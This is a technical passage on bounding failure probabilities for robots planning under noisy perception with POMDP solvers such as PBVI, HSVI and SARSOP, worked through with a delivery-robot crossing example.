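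A solver that compares many policies may use every entry in the table, so all the limits have to hold at once. By the union bound, if each of m intervals fails to contain its true rate with probability at most α/m, the probability that any of them fails is at most α, even if the failures are related. This makes each interval wider. For 95% confidence that two-sided intervals for all four entries of the crossing table hold at once, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to 0.151 and the collision bound to 0.0023, so the robot fails on the same data. The TaxiNet model that Scarbro and Mangal use has 16 states and 16 outputs, so its table has 256 entries. With that many entries, the limit for 30 misses in 300 frames would rise to about 0.18.

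The team can avoid some of this by working out which entries its claim depends on before it sees the data. The claim about the two-look policy depends only on the miss rate. In a two-output table, each row also sums to 1, so only two of the four entries are independent.

These limits are invalid if the frames are near-copies of one another. Suppose the 300 frames come from ten blocked crossings, 30 frames each, and the sensor gets every frame right at nine crossings and every frame wrong at the tenth. The evidence is then one miss in ten trials, and the upper limit is 0.39.

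The limits also apply only to conditions like those of the trials. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) add a check for a new environment. They collect fresh data there, compute a probability distribution over the new error rates, and find the probability that these rates lie within the original intervals. Suppose the delivery robot moves to a new town and misses 10 of 100 obstructions. The observed miss rate is still 0.1, but starting from a uniform prior, the probability that the town's true miss rate is below 0.133 is only about 0.8. The team can then be 80% confident that the collision bound of 0.0018 holds in the new town, and it needs more frames to be more confident.

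### When the second look repeats the first error

The two-look policy's collision probability of 0.001 assumes that the errors are independent. Glare, a lamp post in the line of sight, mud on the lens or a fault in the network can make both looks fail for the same reason. If the second look always repeats the first one's error, the collision probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is five times the permitted 0.002 and no better than with a single look.

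Real sensors probably lie in between. Let c be the probability that the second look misses an obstruction that the first look missed. The collision probability is then 0.1 × 0.1 × c. If the two looks are independent, c = 0.1, and the robot meets its limit as long as c is at most 0.2. If the miss rate is 0.133, the highest rate consistent with the data, c can be at most 0.15.

The team can't estimate c from a table of single frames, so it has to record pairs of looks at different blocked crossings, with the same delay between looks as in service. In 300 pairs, it should expect about three double misses if the errors are independent and 30 if the second look always repeats the first look's error. The team can also apply the Clopper–Pearson limit to the pairs directly and drop the independence assumption. Three double misses in 300 pairs give an upper limit of 0.0256 and a collision bound of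 0.0026, so the robot would fail. With six in 600, it would just pass. The team therefore needs much less testing if it assumes independence, but that assumption is justified only if the errors are independent.

The model of the TaxiNet guard relies on a similar assumption. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, up to ten times, before it aborts. In the model, each new image passes with probability 0.82 whatever happened to the last one, so aborting is extremely rare. If the guard rejected an image because of low sun, it would probably reject the next few as well.

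The standard remedy is to add the cause of the errors to the hidden state. Suppose one crossing in ten has glare that lasts for the whole visit, whether or not the crossing is blocked. The sensor misses an obstruction with probability 0.55 in glare and 0.05 otherwise, so the average miss rate is still 0.1. The model now has four states: blocked or clear, each with or without glare. Errors are independent given the full state, and the collision probability after two looks is

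0.1 × (0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05²) = 0.00325

A sensor test that ignored glare would have produced exactly the same table as before. The next table adds a third look, which the original example does not allow:

| "Clear" readings needed before going | Errors independent | Glare in the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.00325 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0017 |

Looking more times still helps here because the sensor sometimes detects an obstruction through the glare. If a lamp post completely hides the obstruction at more than 2% of blocked crossings, the robot exceeds its limit no matter how many times it looks. It would have to move and look from another angle. A planner can account for the benefit of moving only if the model includes the hidden obstruction.

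The extra states require more computation and data. Each yes-or-no fault doubles the number of hidden states, so ten faults multiply it by 1,024. A point-based solver, which computes values only at sampled beliefs, stores lists with one number per hidden state. Its beliefs also have more dimensions, so it may need many more samples. For each fault, the team has to estimate a separate row of the table, how often the fault appears, and how long it lasts. If only 30 of the 300 blocked frames have glare and the sensor misses 16 of those 30, the upper limit on the miss rate in glare is 0.69. It makes sense to add only the faults that could make several looks fail together, and to merge those with similar effects.

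### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction accounts for perception errors by replacing the network's single state estimate with a set of possible states. Engineers first score how badly the network's output fits the true state on a batch of labelled images, and choose a cutoff that nearly all the scores fall below. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score is below the cutoff. With a target of 95%, the set contains the true state with probability at least 0.95, for any network and any distribution of images. The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that their order carries no information.

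That probability is an average over all images, which can seriously weaken a safety claim. Suppose the set always contains "clear" when the crossing is clear, but contains "blocked" at only half of the blocked crossings. Nine crossings in ten are clear, so coverage is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which meets the guarantee. A robot that goes whenever "blocked" is not in the set would still collide at 5% of all crossings. Calibrating separately for each true state fixes this, but the team then needs enough labelled data for every state, as it does for per-state intervals.

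Changing the policy can also break exchangeability, because the robot then encounters a different mix of states. Scarbro and Mangal acknowledge that researchers have extended conformal methods to several kinds of distribution shift. They object that a prediction set does not give the probability of each output in each state, which the belief update needs.

Conformal sets have a practical advantage over a fixed table because they can be larger for a blurred image than for a sharp one, whereas a table gives every image from the same state the same error rates. The method also works without a complete list of the conditions that affect the sensor, as long as those conditions occur as often in service as in the labelled data.

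Scarbro and Mangal compared the two approaches in simulated TaxiNet runs of 20 steps, using each as a shield, a run-time check that blocks unsafe actions. They assumed no shift in the data. At the settings with the fewest failures, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs but got stuck, with every available action blocked, in 85.5%. The shield built on per-state intervals failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. At the settings that completed the most runs safely, the conformal shield completed 25%, more than the interval shield, but an ordinary belief with point estimates completed 38%. The belief combines evidence from successive images, whereas the conformal shield treats each image separately.

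The two methods can also be combined by using the prediction set itself as the POMDP's observation, with a table of how often each set occurs in each true state. The robot then keeps the information about which images are doubtful, and the table provides the probabilities for the belief update. However, the table has more columns, and each column needs its own confidence limits.

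## Computing lower and upper bounds from sampled beliefs

Once the requirement is expressed as a value and the model includes the sensor's error rates, the solver can start computing the lower and upper bounds at the starting belief. Raising the lower bound is usually easier than reducing the upper bound, because a single good plan proves a lower bound, while an upper bound has to hold for every possible plan.

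The delivery robot's crossing is small enough to work out both bounds by hand. The value is the undiscounted probability of arriving on time without a collision. The two-look policy is optimal, and its value of 0.97785 is the correct answer to compare the bounds with.

### Alpha-vectors and the cost of exact planning

An alpha-vector lists the value of a fixed plan in each hidden state. The plan's value at any belief is the average of these values, weighted by the belief's probabilities. "Go" has the alpha-vector (1, 0), because the robot arrives on time if the crossing is clear and never if it is blocked. "Detour" has (0.95, 0.95). At the starting belief of (0.9, 0.1), going is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and the detour is worth 0.95.

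If Γ is a set of such vectors, the best plan in the set at belief b has the value

V(b) = max over α in Γ of Σₛ α(s) · b(s)

For any fixed number of steps, a finite set of alpha-vectors gives the exact optimal value at every belief. With two hidden states, each vector is a straight line on a graph of value against belief, and the highest line at each belief gives the optimal value. A maximum of straight lines is convex, so the value function is convex, which matters later for upper bounds.

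The number of plans is what makes exact planning so expensive. With no looks left, the robot has two plans. With one look, it can follow either of those plans after each of the two readings, which makes four new plans, or six with the two that don't look. With two looks there are 6² + 2 = 38 plans, with three there are 1,446, and with four about 2.1 million. In general, one more step turns a set of |Γ| vectors into as many as

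|A| · |Γ|^|O|

where |A| is the number of actions and |O| the number of possible readings. In Tag, the 870-state benchmark in which a robot chases a target that moves away from it, there are 5 actions and 30 readings. Two vectors can become more than 5 billion in a single step.

Most of these plans are useless. One, for example, goes ahead after a "blocked" reading and takes the detour after a "clear" one. A solver can delete any vector that is not the best at any belief, but checking each vector requires solving a linear program with one variable per hidden state. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving*, by Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, observes that the number of vectors often still seems to grow exponentially with the number of steps. It calls this the "curse of history", as distinct from the better-known curse of dimensionality, which comes from the number of states. Tracking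 the belief takes little computation by comparison. Robots update beliefs over a million states in real time, while exact planning appears infeasible beyond a few dozen states.

### One backup at one belief

A point-based solver avoids most of this work by planning only for beliefs it has sampled. Its basic operation, the backup, takes a belief b and the current set of vectors Γ and adds one new vector:

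1. For each action a and each reading o, compute the belief that would follow, and find the vector in Γ with the highest value there. Call it αₐₒ.
2. For each action, combine these vectors into a new one: αₐ(s) = R(s, a) + γ · Σₒ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · P(o | s′, a) · αₐₒ(s′)
3. Of the new vectors, keep the one with the highest value at b, and store its action with it.

At the crossing, suppose the solver has the vectors for "go" and "detour" and backs up the starting belief. After a "clear" reading, the crossing is blocked with probability 0.0137, so going is worth 0.9863 and beats the detour. After a "blocked" reading the probability is one third, and the detour is better. The vector for looking once is therefore:

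- If the crossing is clear: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99
- If it is blocked: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855

At the starting belief this is worth 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.855 = 0.9765.

For two looks, the solver can also use the new vector. After one "clear" reading, looking again is worth 0.9882, slightly more than going. After one "blocked" reading, the detour is still best. The entries of the resulting vector are 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.982 and 0.1 × 0.855 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.9405, and the value at the starting belief is 0.97785. The lower bound has risen from 0.95 to the exact optimum in two steps, although the solver can't yet verify that it is optimal.

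Each backup builds one vector per action and keeps one, whereas exact planning would build every combination. A round of backups takes time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, readings and sampled beliefs, and the solver needs at most one vector per sampled belief.

These vectors measure only arrival. To check the collision limit, the solver can keep a second vector for each plan, with the plan's collision probability in each state. This vector is (0, 1) for "go", (0, 0) for the detour, (0, 0.1) for one look and (0, 0.01) for two looks. At the starting belief, the two-look plan has a collision probability of 0.001, as before.

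### Why the lower bound holds at beliefs nobody sampled

An alpha-vector gives the value of a plan in each hidden state. The robot can follow that plan from any belief, so the best achievable value at any belief is at least the vector's value there. The sampled belief influences which plan the solver finds, but not the plan's value in each hidden state.

The argument needs a valid starting point. If every vector in Γ is at or below the value of some real plan, step 2 of the backup produces another vector with the same property. Pineau and colleagues start from a single vector whose entries all equal the lowest possible reward, received forever: R_min/(1 − γ). A better start is a set of "blind" policies, each of which repeats one action whatever the sensor reads. Ross and colleagues give the update for these, which needs no observation model at all:

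αₐ(s) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · αₐ(s′)

The resulting bound is quick to compute but usually loose.

A bound that holds everywhere can still be loose away from the sampled beliefs. Suppose the robot arrives at a crossing that is blocked with probability 0.01, with both looks available. The best of the four vectors found so far is "go", which gives a lower bound of 0.99, while the true optimum is 0.9957. The optimal plan is to look once and go if the reading is "clear". If the reading is "blocked", the robot looks again and goes if the second reading is "clear". The solver did not find this plan because it is not the best at the starting belief of 0.1. If the team wants a claim about a different starting belief, it should run the solver again from that belief.

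### PBVI and its error bound

Point-based value iteration (PBVI), which Pineau and colleagues first published in 2003, alternates between backing up every belief in its sample several times and adding new beliefs, which roughly doubles the sample. It stores only the beliefs and their vectors, computes no upper bound, and stops after a preset number of expansions.

Pineau and colleagues tried five ways of choosing beliefs. Random draws from all possible beliefs work tolerably on problems with fewer than about 20 states and poorly on those with more than 100, because most of the beliefs drawn are irrelevant. The other four methods simulate the robot one step forward from beliefs already in the sample, so every new belief is reachable. One of them tries each action and keeps the resulting belief farthest from the sample. The most successful picks the belief that should most reduce a bound on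 the error.

The bound on the overall error uses the sampling distance δ. This is the greatest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest sampled one, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose that α is the best vector at a sampled belief b, and that the solver uses it at a nearby belief b′, where α′ would be better. The loss is

α′ · b′ − α · b′ ≤ (α′ − α) · (b′ − b)

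because α is at least as good as α′ at b. The right-hand side is at most δ times the largest difference between entries of the two vectors. Entries can differ by at most (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ), so one round of backups loses at most δ times that amount. Each round also inherits the previous round's error, reduced by the factor γ, and the sum of all these losses adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ):

error ≤ (R_max − R_min) · δ / (1 − γ)²

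With a reward range of 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and a sampling distance of 0.01, the error bound is 0.01/0.0025 = 4, which is uninformative because a probability can't be wrong by more than 1. Stopping after a finite number of rounds adds a further error, which shrinks as the rounds continue.

The formula is looser than it needs to be for a probability, because it allows for the maximum reward at every step. A reachability reward comes only once, and all entries lie between 0 and 1. Using these facts removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ) and lowers the bound to 0.2, which is still a hundred times the permitted collision probability at the crossing. Bringing the original bound down to 0.001 would require a δ of 0.0000025. With just two hidden states, it takes about 400,000 samples to ensure that every possible belief is within that distance of a sample, and the number grows exponentially with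 the number of states. The formula proves that PBVI converges, but the bound is too loose to use as a safety figure.

Sampling more coarsely at beliefs many steps away loosens the bound. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (Smith and Simmons, 2012; first presented in 2005) derives a bound in which the allowed distance grows with the number of steps needed to reach a belief. In exchange, the larger number γ¹⁻ᵖ replaces γ in the denominator, where p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the distance may grow. With p = 0.5 and the same figures as before, the bound is 15.6 instead of 4.

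### HSVI: measuring the gap directly

A team can avoid worst-case formulas by also computing an upper bound and subtracting the lower bound from it. The simplest upper bound assumes that the robot can see the true state. At the crossing, this robot would go when the way was clear and take the detour otherwise, which gives a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995. No robot with noisy sensors can do better, because a robot that sees the true state could always ignore the extra information. The best value therefore lies between 0.97785 and 0.995. The lower bound is already exact, so only lowering the upper bound can close the gap.

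Smith and Simmons's heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) improves both bounds together. It stores the lower bound as the maximum over a set of alpha-vectors. Adding a vector can only raise that maximum, whereas the upper bound has to be lowered, so HSVI stores the upper bound as a list of beliefs with a proved value at each.

HSVI makes repeated trips forward from the starting belief. At each belief, it chooses the action with the highest upper bound. If that action is the best, the trip visits the right beliefs, and if it isn't, backups will lower its upper bound until another action has the highest one. HSVI then chooses the reading that contributes most to the remaining gap, taking the reading's probability into account. After the last belief, it backs up both bounds at each belief on the way back to the start.

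Two trips are enough for the crossing, if the solver works out the values exactly once no looks are left:

| | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.045 |
| After one trip | 0.97785 | 0.98685 | 0.009 |
| After two trips | 0.97785 | 0.97785 | 0 |

On the first trip, looking has the highest upper bound. A "clear" reading has probability 0.73 and leads to a gap of 0.0130, which contributes 0.0095. A "blocked" reading has probability 0.27 and leads to a gap of 0.0333, which contributes 0.0090. HSVI therefore follows "clear" and finds that the true value there is 0.9882, because one more look can't fully distinguish clear crossings from blocked ones. After the first trip, all of the remaining gap comes from the "blocked" reading. The second trip follows that reading and finds that another look adds no value, because even if the second reading is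 "clear", the crossing is blocked with probability 0.059 and the detour is still better.

HSVI stops when the gap at the starting belief is at most a tolerance ε that the user sets. A gap t steps ahead counts for only γᵗ as much at the start, so HSVI ends a trip when the gap there is at most ε/γᵗ. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, this tolerance is 0.028 after 20 steps and more than 1 after 90. A gap between two probabilities is at most 1, so when the value is a probability, no trip goes beyond 90 steps. Without discounting, the tolerance stays at ε and this guarantee disappears.

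The gap that HSVI reports is the figure a safety team can use, because it applies to the belief from which the robot will start and reflects the work the solver has done. But it may not become small within a reasonable time. In Smith and Simmons's tests, the bounds met after 13 seconds on a small version of RockSample, in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. On Hallway2, a navigation problem, HSVI soon found an apparently near-optimal policy, but the bounds stayed far apart. On larger problems, the upper bound typically fell slowly while the lower bound rose in jumps.

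### SARSOP: concentrating on beliefs that matter

A robot that acts well never reaches most of the beliefs it could reach by acting badly. *SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) therefore tries to sample only beliefs that an optimal policy would reach. The optimal policy is unknown in advance, so the solver estimates this set and improves the estimate as its bounds tighten. It stores the sampled beliefs in a tree rooted at b₀, and represents the lower bound with alpha-vectors and the upper bound with belief-value pairs.

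SARSOP chooses actions and readings in the same way as HSVI, but it differs in how far it follows a path and in what it throws away:

- It goes deeper than HSVI would if it predicts that this will raise the lower bound at the start. The prediction is the average value of earlier beliefs with a similar initial upper bound and a similar degree of uncertainty.
- It can end a path sooner if the bounds elsewhere in the tree already make a small gap at the start possible.
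- If one action's upper bound is below another action's lower bound, the first action can't be optimal, and SARSOP deletes all the beliefs beneath it.
- It deletes a vector if other vectors are at least as good at, and close to, every sampled belief. HSVI's usual test requires them to be at least as good at every possible belief, so it deletes fewer.

Deleting vectors this aggressively keeps the lower bound valid, because the remaining vectors are still the values of real plans, but it can loosen the bound at beliefs outside the sample. The search ends when the gap at b₀ reaches the target or time runs out, and the bounds are valid in either case.

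Kurniawati and colleagues compared SARSOP with HSVI on six robot tasks. For an underwater vehicle with 2,653 states, SARSOP took 72 seconds to reach a good policy and HSVI took 720. For a robot hand grasping a block by touch, SARSOP took 8 seconds and HSVI took 60. HSVI was faster only on RockSample, where it took 250 seconds and SARSOP took 400, because HSVI has a technique that works well when the robot knows its own position. On Tag, SARSOP reached an average reward of −6.13 in 6 seconds, while HSVI had reached only −6.40 after two hours.

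These times are for reaching a given average reward in simulation. Proving that the policy is nearly optimal can take far longer. In *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025) ran SARSOP for an hour on a slightly different version of Tag, and the gap between the upper and lower bounds was still 41% of the size of the lower bound.

### Better upper bounds

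Most fast upper bounds come from giving the robot information that it won't really have. The less a bound gives away, the tighter it is. The assumption of full observability gives the most. The next step is QMDP, in which the robot is uncertain now but sees the true state after its next action. It has one vector per action, where V_MDP(s′) is the best value from state s′ when the robot can always see the state:

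αₐ(s) = R(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V_MDP(s′)

QMDP gives a valid bound but is a poor guide to when the robot should gather information. It assumes that uncertainty about the state disappears after any action, so giving up reward for a sensor reading never seems worthwhile.

Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, which first appeared in 2000, proposed the fast informed bound. Here the robot learns each state one step late:

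αₐ(s) = R(s, a) + γ · Σₒ maxₐ′ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · P(o | s′, a) · αₐ′(s′)

In QMDP, the next action can depend on the true next state s′. In the fast informed bound, the maximum is outside the sum over s′, so the next action can depend only on the reading. Hauskrecht proves that the fast informed bound is never above the QMDP bound, which is never above the full-observability bound.

Krale and colleagues illustrate the differences with a guessing game. The game has two equally likely states and no useful sensor, and a correct guess earns 1. The player may also wait, and each wait switches the state with probability 0.2. Waiting doesn't help, so the true value is 0.5. Under QMDP, waiting reveals the current state, so the player can wait once and guess correctly, for a value of γ. Under the fast informed bound, the player learns only what the state was before the wait. It is unchanged with probability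 0.8, for a value of 0.8γ. Krale and colleagues add a bound in which the player learns the state two steps late. The state is then the same with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, for a value of 0.68γ². With γ = 0.95, these bounds are 0.95, 0.76 and 0.61.

A longer delay doesn't tighten the upper bound at the crossing. The crossing doesn't change while the robot is there, so a robot that learns the crossing's state late still knows it before it has to go. With two looks available, QMDP, the fast informed bound and the two-step delay all give 0.995, the same as full observability. Krale and colleagues found something similar in RockSample, where the rocks don't change and all the uncertainty is there from the start.

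Another kind of upper bound works in such cases because it uses convexity. If a belief is a weighted average of other beliefs, its value is at most the same weighted average of their values. Suppose the solver has proved an upper bound of 0.97785 for a crossing blocked with probability 0.1. A crossing blocked with probability 0.05 is an even mixture of that crossing and a certainly clear one, which has value 1. Its value is therefore at most 0.5 × 0.97785 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.9889. Assuming full observability would give a looser bound of 0.9975.

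With many stored beliefs, finding the best mixture requires a linear program. Sawtooth interpolation is a shortcut that mixes only one stored belief bᵢ at a time with the beliefs in which the state is certain. The largest weight it can give to bᵢ is

w = min over s with bᵢ(s) > 0 of b(s) / bᵢ(s)

and the remaining probability goes to the certain states. The solver repeats this for each stored belief and takes the lowest result. That result is never below the one from the linear program, so it is still a valid upper bound. In Smith and Simmons's solver, it made updates of the upper bound about a hundred times faster.

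Krale and colleagues combine the two ideas. They express each future belief as a mixture of the beliefs that the robot could have one step after knowing the state. Their optimised bound searches for the best mixture at every step. Their entropy-based bound chooses the mixture once, favouring the most uncertain beliefs, and then reuses it. They prove that all their bounds are valid and at least as tight as the fast informed bound. The table gives a selection of their results, with lower bounds from SARSOP for comparison:

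| Problem | Lower bound | Fast informed | Two-step delay | Entropy-based | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 19.4 | 87.2 | 49.6 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 6 × 6 grid | 6.42 | 8.31 | 8.15 | 7.25 | 7.19 |
| RockSample (7,8) | 20.9 | 28.5 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Tag | −10.8 | −4.75 | −5.58 | −5.57 | −5.64 |
| Hallway2 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In the tiger problem, the new bounds remove more than half of the excess over the true value, but even the best of them is still twice that value. They serve as starting points for a solver, and SARSOP closes the remaining gap there in less than a second. The optimised bound is always the tightest, but it often takes too long to compute. On Hallway2 it had not converged after 20 minutes, whereas the two-step delay bound took 50 seconds.

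Starting SARSOP from a tighter bound usually helps. On a small maintenance problem, the time to converge fell from 612 to 101 seconds with the two-step delay. On a larger version, the gap between the bounds after an hour fell from 18% to 10% of the lower bound's size. On Hallway2, it fell only from 156% to 135%. The smallest gap after an hour among the nine larger problems was 6%. If the value were a probability of avoiding collisions close to 1, that gap would be about 0.06, which is thirty times the 0.002 that the delivery robot is allowed.

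A safety claim also depends on which side of the true value the calculation starts from. Krale and colleagues compute each upper bound by starting from a looser valid one, so the result is still an upper bound even if they stop early. A solver that started from an arbitrary guess might stop while its estimate was still below the true value.

### Why some large problems are easy

The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. When Pineau and colleagues introduced Tag, its 870 states made it one of the largest problems anyone had attempted, but two years later HSVI found an approximate solution in under a minute. In *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, Hsu, Lee and Rong first checked whether the reachable beliefs in Tag occupy only a few dimensions, and found that they occupy at least 860.

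Hsu and colleagues propose the covering number as a better measure. It is the smallest number of balls of radius δ that together contain all the reachable beliefs. They prove that a solver can approximate the value at the starting belief in time polynomial in this number. The algorithm in the proof searches forward from the start, and whenever it reaches a belief within δ of one it has already evaluated, it reuses that belief's value.

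In Tag, the robot always knows its own position, so at any moment it is uncertain only about the target's. The reachable beliefs are therefore spread over about 30 small regions of about 30 dimensions each, and the covering number is at most

30 · (30/δ)³⁰

With δ = 0.01, this is about 10¹⁰⁶. The same method gives about 10⁴³⁰⁰ if the robot's position is hidden too. Both numbers are far too large for us to expect a solution in under a minute, so the theory explains why Tag is easier than it looks but not why it can be solved that quickly.

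Several other features keep the covering number small. Accurate sensors help because they rule out most states. Very poor sensors and erratic movement can also help, because they produce smooth beliefs that a few numbers can describe. In open space without obstacles, the order of a robot's moves doesn't affect its belief about its position, so many different histories lead to the same belief.

The crossing is an extreme case because the robot can reach only six beliefs: one before looking, two after one look and three after two. If a solver samples all six, the sampling distance is zero, and so is PBVI's error bound. Adding hidden glare to the model doubles the number of states, but the robot can still reach only six beliefs as long as the glare lasts for the whole visit. A team worried about how much computation another sensor fault would add should therefore check how many new beliefs the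 fault makes reachable, as well as how many states it adds.

The beliefs that an optimal policy reaches usually form a much smaller set, but Hsu and colleagues prove that approximating the value is still NP-hard when only this set is known to have a small covering number. The problem becomes easy again if the solver is given a suitable set of beliefs that covers this smaller region. Finding those beliefs is the hard part, so SARSOP uses heuristics to search for them.

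### What engineers use now

PBVI is now mainly of historical interest, but HSVI and SARSOP, which are still in use, include its backup. Krale and colleagues describe SARSOP as state of the art. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) reports that researchers usually consider SARSOP the best offline solver for reaching a chosen precision and often use it to calibrate other methods on small and medium-sized problems. SARSOP needs an explicit model that lists every transition and observation probability, while many of its competitors need only a simulator. A team that has tabulated its sensor's measured error rates already has the observation part of such a model.

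Recent papers use and extend these solvers. *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* (2026) applies QMDP and SARSOP as off-the-shelf tools. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025), which deals with planning when several models are possible, describes HSVI with its lower bound initialized by blind policies and its upper bound by the fast informed bound. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) adapts HSVI's search and backup to camera images. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) extends HSVI to rewards that depend on the belief. It keeps HSVI's sawtooth bound and stopping rule, with an iteration limit in case the gap between the bounds doesn't close.

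*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses SARSOP to compute near-optimal policies as a baseline for learned ones. According to the paper, the actions may not be optimal if the solver has not converged, or at beliefs that an optimal policy would never reach. A robot can reach such a belief if its real sensor behaves differently from the one in the model. The lower bound there is still correct for the model, but it may be very low because SARSOP concentrates its search on beliefs that an optimal policy would reach.

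## Bounding failure over missions of unknown length

HSVI and SARSOP are guaranteed to close the gap between their bounds only when the discount factor is below 1, but computing a collision probability requires a discount factor of exactly 1. This isn't a problem at the crossing, where every search soon ends. But a robot that drives until it finds an exit may take 50 steps or 5,000. For such missions, the team must either use discounting, which distorts the probability, or give up the guarantee that the solver will finish.

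### What discounting does to a probability

Discounting lowered the computed collision probability for the crossing by only about a tenth, but the effect grows with the length of the mission. With γ = 0.95, a collision after 60 steps counts as only 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046 of a collision. The solver's bounds are correct for the discounted value, which is lower than the true probability whenever a collision takes time to happen. The lower bound is therefore still valid for the true probability, but the upper bound may be below it.

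Ho and colleagues measured the effect in their 2024 paper on undiscounted problems. A robot on a 20-by-20 grid has to reach a target cell without hitting any of five obstacles. Each move fails with probability 0.5 and leaves the robot where it was, and its sensors have only three possible outputs. They ran SARSOP with several discount factors, for up to 15 minutes each:

| Discount factor | Lower and upper bound |
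|---|---|
| 0.95 | [0.028, 0.049] |
| 0.98 | [0.155, 0.212] |
| 0.99 | [0.332, 0.380] |
| 0.999 | [0.709, 0.721] |
| 0.99999 | [0.781, 0.782] |
| 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ | [0, 1] |
| None (their own solver) | [0.782, 0.783] |

If the target were a hazard, these would be collision probabilities. The solver looks for the policy most likely to reach the target, so an upper bound of 0.049 would mean that no controller could collide in more than 5% of missions, but the worst controller would collide in 78% of them. Even with a discount factor of 0.999, the upper bound is too low by 0.06. This error can't be detected from the gap between the bounds, which is narrow.

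Discounting can also lead the planner to choose a worse policy. With γ = 0.95, a certain collision after 100 steps has a discounted value of 0.006. A planner that minimises this value would choose that collision over a 1% chance of colliding now, which has a value of 0.01.

If the mission can last at most N steps, the team can correct the upper bound by dividing it by γᴺ, because any event within N steps has a weight of at least γᴺ. For 60 steps, this multiplies the bound by 1.06 if γ is 0.999 and by 22 if γ is 0.95. The correction requires a known maximum mission length.

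Moving the discount factor closer to 1 works up to a point on the grid but fails on problems with more loops. In Refuel, a rover crosses a grid without seeing its exact position and has to recharge on the way. On a 6-by-6 grid, the true probability of success is 0.672. With γ = 0.999, SARSOP gives 0.63 for both bounds, which is below the true value. With γ = 0.99999, it gives [0.20, 0.98], which contains the true value but is too wide to be much use.

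### Turning the discount off

Bouton and colleagues ran SARSOP with the discount factor set to 1. Some of their results:

| Task | States | Lower bound | Gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery 10 × 10 grid: visit A and B, avoid C | 101 | 0.904 | 0.0099 | 207 s |
| Drone, 5 × 5 grid | 626 | 0.94 | 0.008 | 78 s |
| Drone, 7 × 7 grid | 2,402 | 0.94 | 0.019 | 3.5 hours |
| Rover, 4 × 4 grid: pick up a good rock, then exit | 65 | 0.749 | 0.0001 | 0.3 s |
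| Rover, 7 × 7 grid: the same, without touching a bad rock | 12,545 | 0.979 | 0.0009 | 87 s |

The drone has to reach a far corner without a ground agent detecting it, and it can see the agent only when the agent is close. On the larger drone problem, the computation ran out of memory before the gap reached the target of 0.01, although this problem has only a fifth as many states as the larger rover problem. Bouton and colleagues attribute this to the drone's belief, which spreads over all the places where the agent might be.

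They also simulated the policy for the slippery grid in 10,000 episodes, and the success rate settled close to the lower bound of about 0.90. The standard error is 0.003, so this is good evidence that the policy performs as computed, at least in the model. The simulation can't confirm the upper bound, which also covers policies the solver did not find.

### How a loop traps the search

Most of these runs reached their target, but without a discount, a run is not guaranteed to do so in general. To see why, suppose the robot at the crossing may also wait, and that waiting leaves the crossing as it was, gives no reading, and leaves the robot with its two looks. Waiting can't help, so the best probability of arriving on time is still 0.97785.

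As before, HSVI starts with an upper bound of 0.995, and after one trip it knows that looking is worth at most 0.98685. It then backs up the starting belief:

U ← max(wait: U, look: 0.98685, detour: 0.95, go: 0.9)

Waiting leads back to the same belief, so its upper bound is the old value of U, which is 0.995. The maximum stays at 0.995 however often the solver repeats the backup. Even after the solver computes the exact value of looking, 0.97785, every number from 0.97785 to 1 satisfies the equation, and the true value is the smallest of them.

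The search gets stuck for the same reason. HSVI follows the action with the highest upper bound, so it selects the wait action, returns to the same belief with the same gap of 0.017, and selects the wait action again. With a discount factor below 1, each wait would lower its upper bound a little, and the solver would eventually select a different action.

Real loops are usually longer, such as driving around a block or back and forth between two corridors. An end component is a set of states or beliefs that the robot can stay inside forever. An upper bound that gets stuck is still valid, so it isn't dangerous the way a discounted one is, but the team can't use it to judge how much better another policy might be.

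Horák, Bošanský and Chatterjee (2018), in *Goal-HSVI*, solved this for a related problem, in which the robot must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost and every step costs at least c_min. They end each trip after at most

T = (C / c_min) · (C − ηε) / ((1 − η)ε)

steps. Here C is the highest expected cost, from any state, of choosing actions at random until the robot reaches the goal. The target gap is ε, and a trip can also end early if the gap is at most ηε, with η below 1. The limit works because long runs are expensive. If too many runs lasted longer than T steps, their cost alone would push the average above C, so the search can ignore what happens after that. The solver also keeps a list of histories it has fully explored, so that each trip covers something new.

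With C = 100, c_min = 1, ε = 2 and η = 0.8, the limit is 24,600 steps. In practice, Horák and colleagues start with a limit of one step and raise it gradually. On the navigation problem Hallway2, where the original HSVI crashed, their solver bounded the cost between 13.4 and 66.4 after 15 minutes.

Their argument doesn't work for a collision probability. Waiting at the crossing costs nothing, so c_min is zero and the limit is infinite.

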